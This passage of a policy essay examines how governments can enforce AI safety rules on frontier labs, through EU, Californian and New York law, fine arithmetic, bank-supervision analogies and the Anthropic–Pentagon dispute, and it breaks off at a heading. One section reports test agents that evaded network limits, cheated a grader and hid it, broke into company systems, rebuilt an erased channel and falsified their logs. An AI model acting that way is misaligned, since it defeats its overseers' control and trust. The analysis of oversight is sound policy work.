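In practice the office prefers to negotiate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with labs its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. If a lab offers during such talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could produce quick results, but it could also produce vague assurances, and Christoph warns that labs would judge from those how willing the office is to confront them.

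### The first four months

On 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Mätzler writes that developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about how they handle large-scale risks (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

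OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, soon became the hardest cases. On 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that Commission officials were talking to both labs. The labs handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found these insufficient and followed up with formal requests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026). The Commission was still asking the two labs questions in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Neither Uuk's summary nor Mätzler's article of 2 December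 mentions a fine.

Four months is too short to judge the Commission timid. Christoph points out that when the Commission gained powers over large online platforms in August 2023, it opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The pace may matter less than whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the labs' tests out of the AI Office's reach. The Commission has an answer in another article of the Act, which tells developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that may arise from the models' "development", sale or use. A court would have to decide how the two provisions fit together. If the lawyers are right,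 the AI Office could recall a model after its launch but do little about the kind of accident that happened in the summer of 2026, when the models were still in the lab.

The office is also short of people. The two units that enforce the rules on models have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, or about two people for each company that received a request in August. Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) described 38 more people who would begin monitoring companies, but Politis reports that about 40 new posts will become available only during 2027. Filling them may take a while, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the application deadline for the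 office's lead scientific adviser had passed without an appointment. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and it can call on a panel of 60 outside experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The Commission will not easily fill the gap with outside experts. When it appoints one, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with a lab in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned by working with the companies that make them.

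### Two states and two institutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The attorney general, who also enforces OpenAI's 2025 agreement, can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

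The act doesn't set a standard that the plan has to meet. A lab breaks the law if it fails to do what its plan promises, so it can comply by promising little. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar weakness, because Meta writes the rules that the board applies. SB 53 does require large developers to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. European lawyers are still arguing about whether European law covers such models.

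New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a lab to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Labs will have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot enforce it yet. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience of overseeing companies that know more about their business than it does.

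Unlike the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, have no statute that would make a lab cooperate. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so it probably has more people who can test a model than the AI Office does. Labs let the two institutes in because their testers find real problems, their approval is worth having, or the lab wants good relations with the government. Those reasons weaken when an institute is about to find something that would delay a launch.

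### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures that Mowshowitz relays. The quarter had 92 days, so its revenue per minute, in dollars, was

$$\frac{16.8 \times 10^9}{92 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 127{,}000.$$

| Fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 8 minutes |
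| A later violation in New York | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| 3% of the previous year's revenue, after a year of 45% growth per quarter | $460 million | 2.5 days |

The last row matters because the European fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's growth in the third quarter at 45 per cent over three months, and calls that disappointing. At that rate, a company's revenue would grow by a factor of $1.45^4$, or about 4.4, in a year, and the fine would shrink by the same factor as a share of its current revenue. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million instead of 3 per cent of turnover.

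Comparing fines with revenue makes them look smaller than they are, because a company pays them out of profit. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the quarter. At that margin, a $1 million fine is about 72 minutes of profit, which is still trivial, but a $2 billion fine is more than a quarter of a year's profit.

Whether such a fine deters a lab depends on what the lab would gain by disobeying, as in the inequality drawn from Feaver's theory. Suppose a lab the size of Anthropic could raise its revenue by 5 per cent for a year by launching a model against an order. That is about $3.4 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $370 million in profit. With a fine of $2 billion, the expected penalty exceeds that profit if the lab's managers put the chance of having to pay, $d \times r$, above 18 per cent. If growth has cut the maximum fine to $460 million, they would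 have to put the chance above 80 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real calculation would probably favour the launch more, because the lab has already paid to train the model and falling behind a rival can cost more than one year's profit.

Labs also risk damage to their reputations, which is probably most of the deterrent under the American state laws. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and a formal finding that it broke a safety law could reduce its market value by far more than $1 million. Customers such as banks and hospitals might also hesitate to use its products.

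Article 101 sets the European maximum fine for withholding documents or refusing access to a model at 3 per cent of turnover, the same as for the underlying breach. A lab with something serious to hide therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Christoph incorrectly puts the maximum for refusing at 1 per cent.

### What OpenAI saw in May and understood in July

All of these powers depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a brief by a United Nations scientific panel to describe what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's training and cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between test runs that engineers meant to keep apart, cheated a program that graded them and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of the systems of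 OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI erased the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on, but a few days after the tests resumed, the agents had made a new board.

Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp what it meant until an audit in July. They had full access to the systems and worked for a company with every reason to want to know, so an official in Brussels reading the company's documents would probably not have understood it any sooner.

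A reporting deadline would not have helped much either. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline start when the lab discovers or identifies an incident, and in May OpenAI had seen only some odd traffic. It is doubtful that California's act would have required a report at all. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

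After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. It had nothing to report until it searched. A regulator might do better by requiring such a search every month, which in Feaver's terms would be a police patrol in place of a fire alarm. The searches would need records that the agents cannot alter, since the agents at OpenAI had falsified logs of their own activity.

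The second case concerns late reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. If OpenAI knew in June or July, a legal reporting deadline with a real penalty could have alerted the government weeks earlier. If OpenAI itself found out late, Australia needed better monitoring inside a foreign company.

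Both American statutes make labs report to officials of the state that passed them, so neither would have required a lab to tell Canberra anything. The European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). That account is disputed, because an unsigned report quotes a Commission official as saying that both labs had informed the Commission first. Either way, the Commission heard from the labs. The Commission notes that it has since held a special meeting of its expert panel on loss-of-control incidents, and it has also opened a confidential channel for lab staff who want to report a breach.

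### How a bank supervisor climbs the ladder

Bank supervisors have spent about a century working out how to oversee companies that know their own business better than any official. They work inside the bank, but the state or an industry levy pays them, so the bank can't cut off their salaries after an unwelcome report. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe their powers as a ladder. A supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning, then an order. Further up, it can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital, and at the top it can revoke the bank's licence. It uses the lower rungs perhaps a thousand times for each licence it revokes.

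Mild measures work because regulators can escalate to stronger ones. A banker answers a regulator's polite letter because an order may follow, and would ignore it if everyone knew that orders never did. The chance of punishment, $r$, therefore affects behaviour long before anyone is punished. The European system for AI escalates from technical talks through information requests and testing to a recall. California's starts with a filing requirement, and the next step is a fine worth eight minutes of revenue.

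Credit Suisse shows how a good set of escalating powers can fail. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers. In a review published in December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022 that found 382 problems for the bank to fix, 113 of them high or critical risks. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Depositors still lost confidence in March 2023, and over one weekend the Swiss authorities arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over the bank.

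Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor has to use its powers as well as hold them, and note that FINMA never used its strongest one, closing the bank. FINMA drew a different lesson and asked for more powers, including the power to fine banks. Both are probably right, but neither more determination nor a fine would have removed the risk that closing a bank of that size could set off a panic at others. That risk made it hard for FINMA to close the bank, and the bank's managers presumably knew this when they read its letters.

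A recall of a leading AI model would raise the same difficulty once European hospitals, companies and ministries rely on it every day. The Commission would do better with a less disruptive measure. Article 93 also lets it "restrict" a model, which might mean barring new customers, or turning off a dangerous function while leaving the rest in service. Stopping the launch of a new model would disrupt even less, because nobody depends on it yet. That makes the emergency power to stop a launch more credible than the recall, even though Regnier's threat of a recall got the headlines.

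A bank needs a licence to open, so its supervisor can shut it down by revoking the licence. None of these authorities has that power over a lab. An AI lab needs no licence to train a model, and the regulator must find a breach before it can act. But bank supervision began without statutes. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. Legislators later adopted the idea.

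### Evaluators with a desk but no brake

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work permanently inside the company with the same access as an employee, an arrangement that borrows from bank supervision. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could have examined the odd traffic in May as it came in. They would be far better able to learn about problems than an official who waits for documents.

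Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. If the lab pays the evaluators, it can stop paying them. The evaluators also have no set way to escalate a disagreement with management, and no final authority to take it to. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish to be an auditor, "and an audit arrives after the training run". They propose that labs pay into a common fund that an independent body administers. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the lab's board and then to that body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could then halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set capability level or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment.

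Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract, because labs could sign one without waiting for a law. The contract would settle who has the right to halt a training run, but the evaluator would still need the lab's engineers to stop it, and a lab that changed its mind could let the contract lapse. They accept that the arrangement needs legislation to last. The power to stop a run also has a drawback they do not discuss. Engineers may speak less freely to an evaluator who could shut down their project than to one who can only write a report.

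Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law requiring labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal meets a good part of the objection, since a public authority could stop training and no lab could cancel that power. Much would still depend on whether an evaluator could take a concern straight to that authority, or only to the lab's management.

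The length of the wait looks tight. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what they had seen in May, so 60 days would barely have been enough in that case, and 90 days would have left a few weeks to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer not to fix a number. They want each lab to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, and to say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step begins. This approach adapts better to a model that is hard to understand, but it gives the lab more room to argue about what "complete" means.

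David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The charge has some merit, because testing, paperwork and resident evaluators cost much the same for a small lab as for a large one, and a company that earns $127,000 a minute can afford them more easily. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will take in evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That condition suits a company in the lead.

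But a rule that makes labs wait before they use a much stronger model most affects the lab with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Its rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. A power to block training would likewise affect only the few companies that can afford the largest runs. Congress could address most of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers, as California does, and by not letting labs choose the evaluators. If labs chose the evaluators or paid them directly, Sacks would share a complaint with Rosenbacke and colleagues.

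## Can a government force a lab that refuses?

Regulators mostly tell a lab to publish something or to stop doing something. In February 2026 the US government tried the harder task of making Anthropic let the armed forces use its models in two ways the company had refused. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

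### Two uses and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

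That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

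Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the country rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

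At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for those that needed to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude that same day, acting on a social media post three days before the Pentagon wrote down its reasons. The president had officials who would carry out his order, while OpenAI's directors could not find anyone to carry out their decision in 2023.

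Anthropic also had an enforcement problem. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, the company could not see what people asked it, alter it or switch it off. Its two restrictions were promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would have had to find out, then sue or withhold the next model. The Pentagon could have signed and quietly ignored the terms. Instead it fought them hard, which suggests that it expected to keep its word if it signed, or that it objected to the principle.

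### One timeline, two rulings

Hegseth made two designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, without first giving it a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. It had also stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, was also the one negotiating with Amodei. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "I think we are very close here". Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president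 had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other statute, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon by two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

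Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions from the same dates. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and still won a large contract. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, so he concluded that the refusal caused the designation. Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism, noting that the company had kept the same restrictions for two years without trouble. Hegseth's threat came after the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Both inferences are reasonable, because the refusal and the criticism came in the same week and partly in the same document.

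The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown Lin that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not reach that question because she thought the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

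On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott.

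### Who should have the last word?

The government's supporters can argue that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Congress and the courts already set limits on surveillance and weapons, and nobody elected Amodei to add more. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong seems to apply. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. A general who reserved the right to decide on such exceptions would soon lose his command. Even if Anthropic judges these two uses well, another supplier might use the same power badly.

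The counterargument is that a company that declines to sell something is not disobeying anyone. Unlike an officer, who accepts a commission and a duty to obey, a supplier is bound only by the contract it signs. Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch. On this view, the government did nothing wrong by looking for another supplier, but it was wrong to punish Anthropic's business with everyone else. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that the Washington ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's words show that it had different threats in mind.

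The disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and the government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. They still disagree about whether distrust after a failed negotiation is a good enough reason to exclude a company from the whole defence supply chain. A person could believe that elected officials must decide how to fight and still want a judge to check their reasons for such an exclusion. Congress could also legislate on the two uses directly, which would leave the decision to elected officials and give labs less reason to write their own rules.

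### Stopping a lab is easier than making it work

The government's mildest tool is to end a contract. It can do this without the lab's help, but the loss costs a large lab little. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, and in the third quarter of 2026 the company took in that much revenue about every 26 hours.

Blacklisting hurts more because it frightens other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then some had begun looking for alternatives. Blacklisting can make a lab's managers reconsider, but if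 they still refuse, the government gains nothing from the lab.

Export controls work faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer that night to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company said the government had given no details of its security concern. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

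The US government got two leading models off the market in an evening. The European AI Office has not attempted this with its recall power. American export law helps explain the speed, because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. It also helped that Anthropic's staff only had to switch the models off and leave them off. The order covered Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens (Fortune, 2026), so if the government had wanted the lab to build something for it, the same order would have locked out some of the people doing the work.

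The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other work. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Nobody has tested whether the Act could override a lab's terms of use. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a compulsory order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons was a product it did not sell. But the department can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, so the argument might well have failed.

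Winning it would have given the Pentagon the legal right to use the Claude it already had, but getting a different Claude would have been harder. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The Pentagon would also soon want a newer model, because a deployed one does not improve by itself. Under the act, the government can punish a company for refusing to train that model, but American law does not let it stop an engineer from resigning. An engineer who stays can work slowly, or report honestly that the retrained model is still unreliable, and few officials could tell whether she had tried.

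The Pentagon's own argument in court weakens the case for compulsion. It said it could not trust Anthropic to deliver an honest update under a contract the company had willingly signed. It would have even less reason to trust an update that the same people made under threat of prison.

Nationalisation would make the government the lab's owner, with control of the weights and computers and the right to appoint managers. The government would owe the shareholders compensation, perhaps about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. A president would also need approval from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

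Taking over a business does not guarantee that its employees will keep working. Franklin Roosevelt took over the country's coal mines during a miners' strike in May 1943. The miners struck again that year under government control, and the dispute ended in November with a pay settlement. The world war and widespread public anger at the strikers had strengthened Roosevelt's position. Miners also had fewer places to go than AI engineers, who could move to another lab. If the government nationalised every lab, engineers could still leave the country or the field.

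### Governments that hire their force

The closest military parallel may be a private company that fights for a state or trains its soldiers. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) separates three kinds of control over force: functional (whether the force can do its job), political (who decides how to use it) and social (whether its use fits the society's values). Hiring private companies can improve functional control while shifting some decisions to whoever supplies or pays for the force. Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" was about political control. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was about social control, and its doubts about Claude's reliability were about functional control.

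Avant also argues that a government influences military companies more by buying from them than by trying to forbid them. After South Africa restricted the trade in 1998, the country's best-known military company, Executive Outcomes, closed, but South African veterans kept working for firms elsewhere. The Pentagon had influence as a customer in 2025, when Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions to keep working with it. Once a government stops buying from a company, it has less to offer, although it can still offer to lift a blacklist.

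A customer's threat to leave is more credible when it has better alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tolerating a contractor's defiance does a government 40 units of harm, and that each month without the contractor's work does 10. If replacing the contractor takes six months, dismissal does 60 units of harm, so the government will tolerate the defiance. If a rival can take over in three months, dismissal does only 30, and the threat is credible. In the inequality drawn from Feaver's theory, dependence on the contractor lowers $r$, the chance of punishment.

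The Pentagon's conduct fits this fairly well. Trump allowed six months for the change and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, perhaps because a contractor that has already lost the work has little reason to help. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it. But Anthropic was not indispensable, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If staff at every leading lab refused the same use, the Pentagon would have nobody to switch to. The officers who resigned together in Bengal had hoped to put Clive in that position.

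A government can badly misjudge such a relationship, as Russia did with the Wagner Group, a private army under Yevgeny Prigozhin. Wagner did much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, and President Putin later said the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. During the battle, Prigozhin publicly insulted the defence minister and the head of the army but kept his post. After Bakhmut fell in May, the defence ministry needed Wagner less, and in June it ordered all such units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July.

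Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a column drove towards Moscow. It turned back about 200 kilometres from the city, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal to drop the charges against Prigozhin. Two months later he died in a plane crash. The Kremlin denied responsibility. The ministry absorbed many of his fighters and much of his business in Africa.

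Both disputes were about a contract and a deadline, but Wagner could resist with tanks, while Anthropic could only decline to work and went to court. The Wagner case supports the point about dependence, because the Russian state moved against Wagner when it needed the company less. But soldiers can usually replace other soldiers. If Wagner had been the only organisation able to make Russia's missiles, absorbing its staff against their will would have gone much worse.

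### China's hold over its AI companies

Chinese officials have powers over companies that American officials lack, and courts are unlikely to stop them. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech ten days earlier. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-owned firm had taken 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has since become a leading AI developer. The stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board, which gave the firm far more influence than a 1 per cent shareholder normally has.

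China can also make it harder for staff to leave. The Information reported in March 2025 that the parent company of the AI lab DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, amid official concern about leaks. An engineer who cannot travel loses her best outside option, which raises $c$, the cost of punishment. An American president could cut off foreign engineers' access to a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but he could not legally stop an American engineer from moving to London just because her skills were valuable.

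Beijing's dependence on technology companies also limits how far it can coerce them. Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view after 2020, and the government's campaign against technology companies wiped out much of their market value. But in February 2025, when growth was slow and AI was a national priority, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

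Even a willing lab may be unable to do what officials want. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from China's Huawei instead of America's Nvidia. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

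## Can control of chips, money and model weights replace obedience?

A government that cannot make an unwilling engineer do good work may still be able to stop her from doing dangerous work by withholding something she needs. After 1945, civilians in the United States tried this with the armed forces, first by keeping part of each nuclear weapon from them and later by having coded locks put on the weapons. An oversight body at an AI lab could try something similar with compute (chips and data centres), money or model weights.

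### Bombs without cores

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American nuclear stockpile to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces asked for custody in 1948, and President Truman refused. Civilian custody was practical because crews inserted the uranium or plutonium core of an early bomb only shortly before use, so the air force could keep aircraft and bomb casings ready while civilians kept the cores. An officer who wanted to start a nuclear war would have needed a core from people outside his chain of command.

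This did not last. Truman released nine cores to the air force in April 1951, during the Korean War. Later bombs had the core sealed inside, and missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes. By the early 1960s, the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

Some of these weapons were in Europe on allied aircraft, although American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had long worried that this custody was "fictional", and some of its members inspected NATO bases in November and December 1960. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, remembered allied fighters ready for take-off with American bombs attached, guarded by a single young American sentry. The committee also distrusted what the Pentagon told it. James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that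 the Defense Department could be accused of leaking secrets that suited it and suppressing inconvenient unclassified facts.

The inspectors recommended electronic locks, later known as permissive action links, which block a weapon's arming circuit until somebody enters the right code. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May officials told the committee that President Kennedy would resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. In June he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, and in March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

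Officials disagreed about how much the locks would achieve. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprinted history, quotes an official named Pender, who said a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main reason to do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought existing custody was satisfactory and distrusted anything that might bypass the chain of command. A lock also cannot stop a commander who already has the code.

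### Always and never

Feaver wrote about these locks in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a decade before *Armed servants*. He describes an "always/never" dilemma in which leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. If only the president has the code, a rogue officer cannot fire, but an enemy who kills the president may leave the country unable to retaliate. Giving commanders the code too would preserve the ability to retaliate, but it would also let a rogue commander fire.

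The American navy favoured "always" and kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, because a submerged crew might be unable to receive a code. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the government was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock the air force's Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the locks were installed, but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, set every code to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

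Outsiders cannot settle that dispute. If Blair was right, civilian leaders believed for years that the lock worked, when the officers it was meant to restrain had made it useless. A lock shifts the problem of obedience from the people who fire the weapon to the people who set and guard the code, and civilians still have to check on those people.

### The power of the purse

Legislatures have used money to control armies for centuries. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made a peacetime army illegal without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Officers therefore have to keep asking for approval, and the legislature can refuse without first catching anyone disobeying. In 1973 Congress ended the American bombing of Cambodia by banning spending on combat there after 15 August.

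Executives have found several ways around legislatures' control of money. In 1907, a senator said Congress would not pay to send the navy's battleships to the Pacific. President Theodore Roosevelt answered that he already had enough money to get them there, and that Congress could leave them there if it chose. Congress then provided the money. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, Reagan administration officials raised money for them from Saudi Arabia and from secret arms sales to Iran.

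Prussia's parliament suffered a worse defeat after it refused to fund an army reform in 1862. The new minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, collected the taxes and spent them on the army anyway for four years. After the army had beaten Austria, parliament approved the spending retrospectively. Its legal power over the budget had little effect because the tax collectors and paymasters obeyed Bismarck.

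### Money that a lab has already promised

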